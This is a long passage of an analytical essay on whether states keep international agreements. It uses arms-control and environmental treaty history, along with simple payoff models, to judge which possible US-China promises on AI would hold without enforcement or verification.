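Some of the successes in *On Compliance* also involved threats. Years of urging had failed to get Japan to join a temporary halt to whaling, but it joined when the United States threatened trade sanctions. In 1989 the members of the treaty on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade, and the United States and several European countries pressed Japan, a major buyer, to accept the ban. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and the members threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Japan accepted the ban, and the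 head of its Environment Agency supported the decision as a means "to avoid isolation in the international community".

The ivory case seems to support the penalty-coordination view, since several states threatened penalties together after making a joint decision. It is an odd case, though, because the treaty allowed any member to opt out of the ban, so Japan would have broken no rule by doing so. The other states cared more about saving the ban, which might have collapsed without Japan, than about Japan's legal right to refuse it.

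### Talking to a violator

Instead of sanctions, Chayes and Chayes recommend better procedures for settling disputes over an agreement's text, technical and financial help for states that need it, and transparency about what each party is doing. These come together in a process they call jawboning, in which other governments repeatedly ask a suspected violator to explain itself and examine its answers. A state that made an honest mistake or lacked the means to comply can show this. A deliberate violator gradually runs out of excuses and must either obey the rule or openly defy it. Chayes and Chayes think open defiance is uncomfortable even for a powerful country.

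The radar at Krasnoyarsk is their main example. American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed, but the radar stood deep inside the country and pointed northeast over Siberia, as an early-warning radar might. The Americans raised the matter for years, sometimes at the highest level, until the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout, and Washington never seriously pursued withdrawal.

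This was only partly persuasion. The United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, and Downs counts barring a state from other cooperation as punishment. The Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted such agreements. Antonia Chayes later read the classified minutes of the committee where the two sides discussed alleged violations, and found little cooperation and much finger-pointing under Reagan. She still thought it had been valuable to keep talking.

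North Korea turned out worse: Chayes and Chayes reported in 1993 that it had accepted nuclear inspections under stringent pressure, but it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Perez, a former State Department lawyer, had already argued in *Who Killed Sovereignty?* (1996), a review of their book, that the case called for both the legal language of breach and patient management. The United States used both over Krasnoyarsk, accusing the Soviet Union of a breach while continuing to negotiate.

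### How transparency can deter

A state may decide not to cheat because it expects to be found out, even if no other country would impose a penalty. Many violations help the violator only while they are secret. A rival that discovers a forbidden weapon can build its own or find a defense, and the violator has then wasted its money. Carter administration officials described adequate verification as the ability to spot significant evasions in time to respond effectively.

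Some illustrative figures show what this requires. Suppose that cheating is worth 12 to a state that keeps it secret and −2 to a state whose rival discovers it early enough to cancel the advantage. With d for the chance of such a discovery, cheating is worth

12(1 − d) − 2d = 12 − 14d,

which is negative when d is above about 0.86. Nobody has to organize a coalition here, so the free riding that weakens coordinated penalties is no obstacle. But the chance of discovery has to be very high. At 0.5 cheating is still worth 5, and at 0.1 it is worth 10.6. The rival also has to be capable of catching up.

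Transparency also reassures honest parties. A government that can see its rival complying has less reason to prepare in secret in case its rival stops.

The history of oil pollution treaties shows how much compliance depends on being able to see violations. From 1954, treaties limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea. Officials could hardly monitor what captains did there, and stricter limits brought only modest improvement. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization changed the rule to require new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that oil and water could not mix. Shipping authorities can easily check for these tanks, and Chayes and Chayes report that compliance has been close to 100 percent, although the new rule was expensive for owners.

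An unverified agreement may lack this kind of information. The ABM Treaty had no inspectors, but the two sides had agreed not to attack each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and they had a committee to discuss what the satellites photographed. Antonia Chayes notes that they even opened the roofs of missile silos as a satellite passed over, to show that the declared missiles were still there. The American and Chinese promises about AI include no such arrangements.

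Jawboning also works less well when the facts are hard to establish. After an anthrax epidemic in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States suspected an accident with a biological weapon, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. That excuse lasted for more than a decade. Chayes writes that the case remained a mystery until relations thawed and information became easier to get. The Soviet excuse for the Krasnoyarsk radar failed because anyone with a satellite could see where the radar was and which way it faced.

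### Missile defenses with and without a treaty

One passage in *On Compliance* comes close to the penalty-coordination view by comparing reactions to the same Soviet missile defense with and without the ABM Treaty. Without the treaty, Chayes and Chayes write, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built the defense, and the United States would have responded with its own or with some other suitable move. Building it in breach of the treaty would have provoked "a hostile reaction across the board" and endangered cooperation between the two countries for a long time.

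This is a concession that an agreement can make punishment heavier, which is part of what the penalty-coordination view requires. "Across the board" here means across many subjects, from arms to trade, and the United States is still the only country reacting. In the terms used earlier, the treaty raises P, the size of the penalty, and probably the chance that the injured party imposes it. The passage is not evidence about whether other countries, such as France or Japan, would join in.

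Chayes and Chayes also explain the reaction differently. They offer the passage as evidence that states take obligations seriously, and they expect outrage rather than a calculated effort to deter the next violator. The difference hardly matters to a leader thinking of cheating. If a violator reliably loses its trade and its next arms agreement because of outrage, the outrage deters in the same way as a planned sanction.

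They support the point with American anger at treating treaties as "scraps of paper". The phrase dates from 1914, when Germany invaded Belgium despite a treaty guaranteeing Belgian neutrality. Former President Theodore Roosevelt was among the Americans who were outraged, but their outrage did little to penalize Germany. The United States, which was not a guarantor of the treaty, stayed out of the war until 1917, when German submarine attacks on shipping were a more immediate reason to enter. Britain, which was a guarantor, went to war at once.

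The missile-defense example is hypothetical, and the actual breach, the radar at Krasnoyarsk, drew a milder response. The United States protested and held up future agreements, but it did not break off relations or abandon the treaty. One misplaced radar was a much smaller matter than a nationwide defense, so this response is consistent with the passage. But it suggests that the size of the reaction depends on how much the breach threatens the injured state, as well as on the broken promise. A promise between the United States and China may add, at most, a heavier reaction from the other party to a breach.

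### Which promises about AI the model fits

The managerial model is most useful for promises that governments have little reason to break but may still fail to keep. Reporting AI incidents may be one such promise. Downs, who is otherwise critical of the model, lists notification procedures for nuclear accidents among the agreements that need no enforcement, because neither side does better by following its own rules. This reasoning is convincing for the procedures, such as whom to call and what to tell them, but less so for the decision to call at all. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster for two days, until radiation had reached Sweden. A government might similarly want to hide an embarrassing AI incident, and other countries might have no comparable way to detect it.

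Even so, much could go wrong with the US-China channel through confusion, and the managerial remedies apply to those failures. The two governments could define what counts as an incident, require their companies to report incidents quickly, and review each call afterwards to see what failed. If a government misses an incident because a company never reported it, that government needs better domestic rules, and a penalty would not create them.

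Exchanging safety practices is another good fit. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary published two months before the September summit, proposed "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own security, and the two would share some of what they learn. The most valuable knowledge to share might be how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape its operator's control. Some of these tests could also help a country build the dangerous ability, so Sheehan would share only methods that improve safety much more than capability. A technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

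Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's word. But if Chinese officials said they were testing for some danger, a technical conversation would often show the Americans whether they had thought seriously about it. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume that it has none, and may race harder. The reassurance from such talks resembles what Chayes and Chayes expect from transparency, but the talks mostly reveal competence. A government may understand a test and still not run it, and Sheehan accepts that the talks do not guarantee action.

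Modest agreements can lead to stricter ones. The 1985 ozone convention required little beyond cooperation and sharing information. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out by that date. Chayes and Chayes attribute the first step to a growing scientific consensus. Downs adds that the big American producers had developed substitutes, which gave them a reason to lobby for the limits. It is hard to name an AI company that would profit similarly from a limit on its own models.

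Sheehan would treat any binding agreement as a bonus and would refuse if China offered safety measures only in return for looser chip export controls. Under this approach, each government would do what its own interests call for "regardless of what the other does". Such an arrangement is easy to keep, so even perfect compliance would not resolve the selection problem, which is that states may have signed only what they already meant to do.

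## The view that easy compliance means shallow agreements

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) offer another possible explanation for the good compliance record behind the managerial model. They accept that states mostly keep their agreements and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but deny that future agreements can therefore do without enforcement. Governments choose which agreements to make, and if they can't count on enforcement, they will mostly choose ones that are easy to keep.

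### The orchestra that switched to Haydn

Downs and his coauthors illustrate the mistake with a story. A school board member doubts that orchestras need so many rehearsals. Her district has cut them by 75 percent, while a rival district has kept its music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in each district, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals do nothing for the music and only make money for the teachers. But orchestras that rehearse less tend to pick easier pieces. Her district's orchestra may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which counting mistakes wouldn't reveal.

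Few governments will spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to break, so the agreements that exist are probably easier to keep than many that governments could have made. Because of this selection problem, a low count of treaty violations doesn't by itself show that states would keep any promise they made, though they might.

Downs and colleagues propose measuring how demanding a treaty is by its depth of cooperation, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have charged a 20 percent tariff anyway, a treaty that limits the tariff to 20 percent has no depth, while one that limits it to 5 percent has a good deal. Nobody can observe the tariff that the country would have charged, so they suggest substituting the level when the states signed, or a projection of the trend in the years before. They admit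 that both substitutes are crude.

A shallow agreement can still be valuable. A hotline between two nuclear powers hardly changes what either does from day to day, but it could prevent a war.

### Why deeper treaties are harder to hold

The argument is based on a model of two trading countries. Without a treaty, each would charge a tariff of 100 percent. Both would gain if they cut their tariffs by the same amount. But each government would gain even more by raising its own tariff again while the other kept its tariff low, because protected industries reward it with money and votes. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods, and both return to high tariffs. This threat deters cheating if the cheater would lose more in those periods than it gained by cheating.

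The model's discount factor is 0.95, so a loss of 100 in the next period matters as much as a loss of 95 now. Two periods of punishment therefore amount to a loss of 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85, times what the treaty is worth per period. Punishment that never ends amounts to a loss of 0.95 / (1 − 0.95), or 19, times that value.

With these assumptions, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs the threat of two periods of punishment. Longer punishments can support deeper cuts, but only up to 37.19 percent. Beyond that, a country gains more by cheating than it would lose even from endless punishment, so the treaty can't hold.

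The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, which limits how deep the cuts can go. A government that sets its own tariff has already picked the rate that suits it best. Moving slightly away from that rate, say from 100 to 99, hurts it very little, so it would gain little by going back. Each further cut hurts more than the one before. In the formula that Downs and colleagues use for the governments' payoffs, the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the gain. The benefit of the treaty comes mainly from the other country's lower tariff, and it rises much more slowly.

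The table uses illustrative payoffs chosen to fit both of the model's results. For a cut of x percent, the treaty is worth x − 0.01x² per period, and cheating brings a one-time gain of 0.32x².

| Cut in tariffs | Worth of the treaty per period | Gain from cheating once | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 8 | 2 periods |
| 10% | 9 | 32 | 5 periods |
| 20% | 16 | 128 | 11 periods |
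| 30% | 21 | 288 | 25 periods |
| 40% | 24 | 512 | Even endless punishment is too little |

The exact ceiling of 37.19 depends on the payoffs and matters little, but deeper agreements need heavier punishment in other subjects too. The punishment needed depends on the cheater's gain, which may be larger or smaller than the harm to the victim, so a punishment that seems fair may still be too light to deter cheating.

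In the model, the injured country does the punishing, so enforcement doesn't require a court or a world government. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement "may well be decentralized" and need not involve perfectly coordinated action by every party. Their examples include Henry Kissinger's policy of linking separate issues in US dealings with the Soviet Union, and American laws that penalize countries for undermining fishery and wildlife agreements. These examples slightly weaken the penalty-coordination view, because if one powerful country can enforce a treaty with its own threats, it matters less whether the text helps many countries act at once.

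### Shallow treaties, and three that were not

Downs and colleagues looked for evidence in the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945. One of the best known was the 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, which froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was not building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. Both could still add missiles on submarines and improve the missiles they had.

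SALT II, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1979, required real cuts in launchers or bombers. But it let the number of intercontinental missiles with several separately aimed warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985. Total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles permitted on bombers, could rise by 50 to 70 percent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat found "a remarkable compatibility" between the limits and what both sides were planning to build.

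Their environmental example, the Montreal Protocol, is more surprising, because halving the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals seems like a deep commitment. But most of the early cuts came before governments had ratified the treaty, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that it formalized reductions polluters were already willing to make. That may be right about the first few years, but the protocol is still an odd example of a treaty without enforcement, since its members could suspend a violator's trading rights.

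Three later arms treaties don't fit the argument well, because they made large cuts without including penalties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) greatly reduced the opposing armies there. START cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent.

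Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements with little enforcement exist. But they doubt that the CFE, START and INF treaties were as deep as they look, because the usual comparison is with a Soviet state that was disappearing. They write that nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behavior during the Second World War with its behavior afterwards. This objection is fair for CFE and START, signed in 1990 and 1991, but weaker for the INF Treaty, signed in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. Later events strengthen their case, since the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. All three treaties also gave each side the right to inspect the other, so they don't show that states will keep a deep agreement with no verification.

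### Does enforcement grow with depth?

Downs and colleagues think a better test is to follow one subject over time and see whether enforcement becomes stronger as the rules become stricter. They point to trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, a government could block a ruling against itself, and members had authorized sanctions only once. The negotiations that created the WTO lowered many trade barriers and reversed the voting rule, so a ruling now stands unless every member agrees to reject it. If the losing government neither changes its policy nor offers compensation, the other side automatically gets permission to retaliate. On their reading of the negotiations, governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without this protection against cheating.

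The same thing seems to have happened in the European Union. The Maastricht Treaty, which took effect in 1993, deepened integration and for the first time allowed the EU's court to fine governments that ignored its judgments. Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, reports that the European Commission proposed fines in 21 cases from 1997 to 2000, ranging from 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day. The court had to impose a fine in only one case, against Greece for dumping waste in Crete.

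Most governments had given in long before a fine was possible, though the result looks like successful deterrence. Of the 15,577 cases that the Commission formally opened between 1978 and 2000, only 38 percent went on to the next stage and 11 percent reached the court. The Commission also negotiated, published lists of offenders and paid some of the costs of complying. Tallberg concludes that threats and help work best together, so each school is partly right. Governments also did not choose all of the stronger enforcement. In 1991 the court made states compensate citizens harmed by a breach of EU law, a remedy that governments had decided against.

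Chayes and Chayes offer oil tankers as a success for transparency, because separate ballast tanks made violations easy to see. But a port could also detain a tanker that lacked the required certificate, and a single day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine. Downs and colleagues accept that transparency was critical to the new rule's success, but they think the power to detain ships or bar them from port was critical too. They are probably right, although this does not show how much of the improvement came from each.

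Downs later compared fifty environmental agreements. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions stronger than non-binding arbitration, and ten specified sanctions or something similar. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74. This is the broadest evidence for the argument, but Downs measured depth by how much behavior had changed since the states signed, whatever the cause, so a factory that closed in a recession would have made an agreement look deeper.

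Even governments that want deep cooperation may not want strong penalties. A leader who favors free trade still expects occasional recessions in which protecting an industry would win many votes, though no one can predict when. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating and low enough to let them cheat when they badly want to.

### Cheating on the Washington Naval Treaty

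According to the managerial model, most violations result from unclear texts, lack of means and the slowness of change. Downs and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty to show that governments also cheat on purpose. They describe it as the most ambitious treaty in the history of arms control and the one with the most compliance problems. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it on 6 February 1922. It limited battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. According to the U.S. Navy's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the parties could build as many cruisers as they liked, but each one was capped at 10,000 tons.

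This was a deep agreement, because the three largest naval powers had to scrap warships they had already built or begun. It was also unverified. Governments told each other the size of their new ships, but no foreign inspector had the right to check.

Some of the information the states gave each other was false. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent heavier than announced. Robert Kaufman, who wrote a history of these agreements, found that Japan "broke the rules seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those its officials knew of or suspected. Of the four steps that the penalty-coordination view requires, enforcement usually failed at the second, and otherwise at the third.

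Some of the examples are weaker than others. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, but the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. This is the sort of dispute over wording the Chayeses would expect. The most dramatic case, the battleship *Yamato*, was 95 percent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty and refusing to sign the next one.

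The parties mostly respected the limits on the number of battleships, which other navies could count. They cheated more on weight, which is hard to judge from a distance. The treaty is a counterexample to the claim that unverified agreements are always shallow. It also suggests which parts of a deep agreement are likely to fail without inspections.

### A broken treaty can achieve more than a perfect one

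How much those violations matter depends on what the navies would have built otherwise. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance, which is whether behavior matches a rule, from effectiveness, which he defines as how much the rule changes behavior in the desired direction. Both schools sometimes confuse the two.

States can comply very well with an agreement that has no effect. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas at about the number of whales the industry wanted to catch. Members complied almost perfectly, apart from the Soviet Union, which seems to have falsified its figures. After the Soviet economy collapsed, its successor states met many of their pollution targets because so many factories had stopped working. So far, these cases support Downs and colleagues. Raustiala even uses Henkin's own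 line against him, arguing that nations would also keep almost all of their obligations if international law simply described what they were already doing.

A law can also change behavior even when it is often broken. Los Angeles violated the American limits on ozone pollution for decades, but the number of days it did so fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999, probably in part because of the law. Many drivers ignore speed limits, but the limits still slow some of them down. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent within months.

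This weakens the practical conclusion that states should avoid deep agreements until they can enforce them. If one treaty requires a 40 percent cut and the parties deliver half of it, while another requires 5 percent and they deliver all of it, the first has a worse compliance record but achieves four times as much. It is the better treaty as long as the parties can tolerate the cheating, which is easier for smog than for weapons.

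### Can anyone measure depth?

Judging whether an agreement is shallow requires knowing what states would have done without it. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* describes one method. Researchers estimate what would have happened with no agreement and what would have been best for all the parties together, then measure how far actual behavior moved from the first toward the second. If a group of countries would have emitted 100 units of a pollutant, the ideal was 40 and they emitted 85, the agreement achieved 15 of a possible 60 units of reduction, or a quarter. For pollution, researchers can base the ideal on the costs of cutting emissions and the damage emissions cause. Comparable figures don't exist for AI or for most security agreements.

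Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, object that depth has several parts, which can have opposite effects on participation. They studied more than 200 global environmental treaties to see what attracts members. Treaties with specific obligations drew fewer countries, while those that offered financial or technical help, or a way to settle disputes, drew more. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no clear difference. If that is right, governments don't have to leave out enforcement to get others to join.

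There are two reasons for caution. First, specific obligations need not be deep, since a treaty can state precisely what everyone is already doing. Second, the study could count only treaties that negotiators had finished. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest problems may never result in a finished treaty, which is the same selection problem at an earlier stage.

### Starting shallow or starting small

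Defenders of shallow agreements can argue that they are a first step. Governments that meet regularly may come to trust each other, learn more about the problem and accept stricter rules, as members of the ozone treaties did. Some scholars conclude that a new agreement should include nearly every state, demand little and avoid penalties, which might discourage states from joining.

Downs tested this advice against the same environmental agreements. Fourteen had started in the recommended, inclusive way, while seven had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted others over time. The typical agreement that started small and strict was 53 percent deeper on his scale than the typical inclusive one, and a difference remained when he allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the inclusive agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements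 had also increased their membership by an average of 308 percent.

Twenty-one agreements is a small sample, and states that were already willing to do more probably chose the strict form, so the form may not be why they did more. The strategy is also hard to apply to frontier AI. A small club that excluded the United States or China would lack one of the two countries that matter most, and a club of only those two would have no third country to help enforce its rules.

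### Shallow and deep promises about AI

The American and Chinese promises on AI are shallow by any of these measures. Holding talks and opening a channel for incidents require very little of either government. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that both already wanted humans to control nuclear launches, the 2024 statement has almost no depth either. Both governments will probably keep these promises, but that will not be evidence that they would keep a limit on the computation used to train an AI model. The promises may still be useful, because an incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even though it restricts nobody.

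The promises may be shallow because some governments see no benefit in limits, in which case better enforcement would not make them deeper. Trump, for example, said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology alone. This is a general weakness in the argument of Downs and colleagues, since the text of a shallow agreement doesn't show whether states feared cheating or had little to gain from a deeper one.

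The tariff model suggests what would make a real limit on frontier AI harder to sustain, for governments that did want one. It assumes that the other side always sees a violation. In the illustrative version above, if cheating had only a 50 percent chance of being detected, the deepest cut that endless punishment could support would fall from about 37 percent to 23 percent. If leaders saw every violation but cared less about the future, with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.95, it would fall to 11 percent. Both problems are plausible for AI, where outsiders may miss a violation and some leaders may think that the next few years will decide everything. The model also assumes that the two sides keep dealing with each other after one has cheated, leaving time for punishment. That assumption would fail if one side gained a lead in AI that the other could never close.

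None of this contradicts the penalty-coordination view. If a clear text makes joint penalties more likely, cheating becomes riskier, and states can sustain a somewhat deeper agreement than they could without that text. But in the environmental cases that Downs examined, states that wanted a deeper agreement usually wrote the penalties into it. An AI agreement that left them out would depend on other governments to improvise them.

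A limit on AI could also become deep even if its text stayed the same. Suppose that the largest training runs would otherwise triple in size each year, and that two governments agree to a cap at nine times today's largest. For two years the cap requires nothing, and both comply. In the third year it requires them to train with a third of the computation they would otherwise have used, and in the fourth with a ninth. Their perfect record from the first two years would be almost no evidence of whether they would continue to comply, and the temptation to cheat would grow every year.

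## The view that unverified limits reward cheats

A shallow agreement may achieve little, but some analysts think a deep one can do harm if nobody can verify it, because it holds back the states that comply and gives an advantage to those that don't. On this view, a government that wants a limit and would keep it should still refuse to sign unless it can verify what the others do.

Some illustrative figures show when this would be right. Suppose that two rivals each get 0 with no agreement and gain 5 if both keep a limit. If one cheats in secret, the honest one falls behind and loses 15. With q for the chance that the other side cheats, signing and complying is worth

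5(1 − q) − 15q = 5 − 20q,

which is negative when q is above 0.25. An honest government that sees more than a one in four chance of cheating does better with no agreement. Now suppose that inspections always expose the cheating early enough to cut the loss to 3. Signing is then worth 5 − 8q, and the government can sign as long as q is below 0.625. It still doesn't trust its rival much, but being wrong costs less.

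### Two responses to distrust

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, applied this reasoning to AI in May 2026, a week before Trump met Xi in Beijing. R Street advises talking to China but signing nothing. It argues that a rival may leave a treaty openly once the others have planned around its limits, as Japan left the Washington naval system, or stay in and cheat secretly, as the Soviet Union did after the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. R Street thinks AI is vulnerable to both, because an AI program that obeys a limit looks just like one that breaks it, and AI has no measure equivalent to a warship's tonnage. It would keep regular talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms, which don't constrain anyone. It fears that officials who want something to announce after a summit will let the talks lead to binding limits.

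The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, distrusts promises as much but wants a far stricter agreement than any government has proposed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for any above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust each other. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that companies would lose money, that inspections might leak sensitive information and that a member government might still run a hidden project.

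R Street and MIRI disagree partly about whether checking is possible. R Street thinks it is nearly hopeless, while Scher and colleagues at MIRI think it is practical for now, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. R Street also worries about losing ground to China, whereas Scher and colleagues worry that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. Leaders who shared that belief would be less tempted to cheat, since cheating would endanger their own countries too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

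### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is the best evidence for this view. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its program, then proposed a treaty. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft included a ban on research and a provision for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text and left both out. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

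R Street writes that the Soviet Union began its secret program immediately after signing. But Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the program to about 1928 and says the Soviet government decided to expand and modernize it sometime between 1969 and 1971. The treaty therefore didn't prompt the expansion, though it didn't stop it either.

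Soviet leaders may not have thought they were taking advantage of an honest rival. In August 1972 their health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet scientists who had worked in the program later said that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had told them the Americans were secretly continuing their own. Zilinskas thinks that the intelligence chiefs knew better but may not have told everyone else. Some generals and scientists also had reason to exaggerate the American threat, because doing so brought them money. The Soviet documents on these decisions are still secret, so nobody can say how many leaders believed the story. If some did, the lack of verification did harm because the United States was keeping its promise and they didn't believe it.

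### An outbreak that proved nothing for thirteen years

The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in the spring of 1979, which killed at least 68 people, gave outsiders their best clue to the Soviet weapons program. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the American intelligence reports on it. The first public report appeared in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979, and the CIA judged the evidence insufficient to blame a weapons program. When more details appeared in early 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, which meant the United States had held part of the evidence for months without recognizing it.

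The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. The Soviet Union still blamed contaminated meat and let no investigators into the city. Nothing in the treaty's text could disprove its account. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review its evidence, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. The convention also allows defensive research, so even proof of a leak from a military laboratory would not have proved a breach. The US Defense Intelligence Agency described peaceful and military disease research as "virtually indistinguishable". The United States had also damaged its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators could not substantiate.

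No group of states penalized the Soviet Union over the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The United States cut grain sales and led an Olympic boycott in 1980, but over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and no government filed a complaint. President Ronald Reagan's administration repeated the accusation that the Soviet Union had violated the convention for years. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union set up a new facility in Kazakhstan to replace the production it had lost at Sverdlovsk.

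### What happened once the West knew

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, a huge weapons organization disguised as a civilian one. The whole program, including military laboratories, had more than 50 sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Britain and the United States kept his account secret. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reports that President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev when they met in Malta that December. They had other urgent business, including the future of Germany.

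Kremlin papers that Hoffman obtained show that in January 1990, after Soviet officials realized how much Pasechnik could reveal, the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every Soviet denial, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day. In May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in private. The US secretary of state, James Baker, gave his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the program. Shevardnadze's prepared reply in August was "We have no biological weapons." After long negotiations, British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

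The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The quiet protests of 1990 fit this description well, but Washington's public accusation of 1980, made on circumstantial evidence, does not. There was also a case for discretion in 1990, because a public scandal might have weakened Gorbachev while he was negotiating over Germany and nuclear arms.

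The admission came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed the KGB and the army had lied to him. He told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were right, and said so publicly in May. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that June and in 1994 published his conclusion that the anthrax had come from the military site.

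Other governments then helped Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* describes extensive international assistance to keep dangerous materials and expertise from spreading, though most of these programs dealt with nuclear weapons. Helping was sensible, since penalties would have fallen on the government that confessed. But it also meant that no penalty ever followed one of the largest known breaches of an arms treaty. Zilinskas writes that, despite the confession, senior officials under Vladimir Putin went back to calling the Soviet program purely defensive.

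### The inspections that Washington refused

From 1995 the convention's members tried to add checks. By July 2001 they had a compromise text. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, count more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states as willing to work from it. The United States then rejected the text, and the talks collapsed.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave his reasons in a speech published by USINFO, a US government information service, as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant to the convention, and that the list kept changing. Inspectors would see only a small and almost random sample, mostly in countries that nobody suspected. Even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce reliable information, he said,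 but they could expose business secrets and American biodefense work. He argued that the United States had the most to lose because its biodefense program was the largest any participant had described.

So the United States, which had spent the 1980s accusing Moscow of cheating, decided that these inspections would be worse than none, but it did not reject the treaty itself. Mahley told reporters the same day that all 143 members were still bound by it, according to USINFO. The United States has remained a member, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule against signing agreements one can't verify. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a meeting of the members that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

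### Access that reassures also exposes

Mahley's complaint is an example of a general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals don't simply let each other look. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another offers it something, such as concessions in a dispute, for not doing so. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps a deal when

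(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λW − k.

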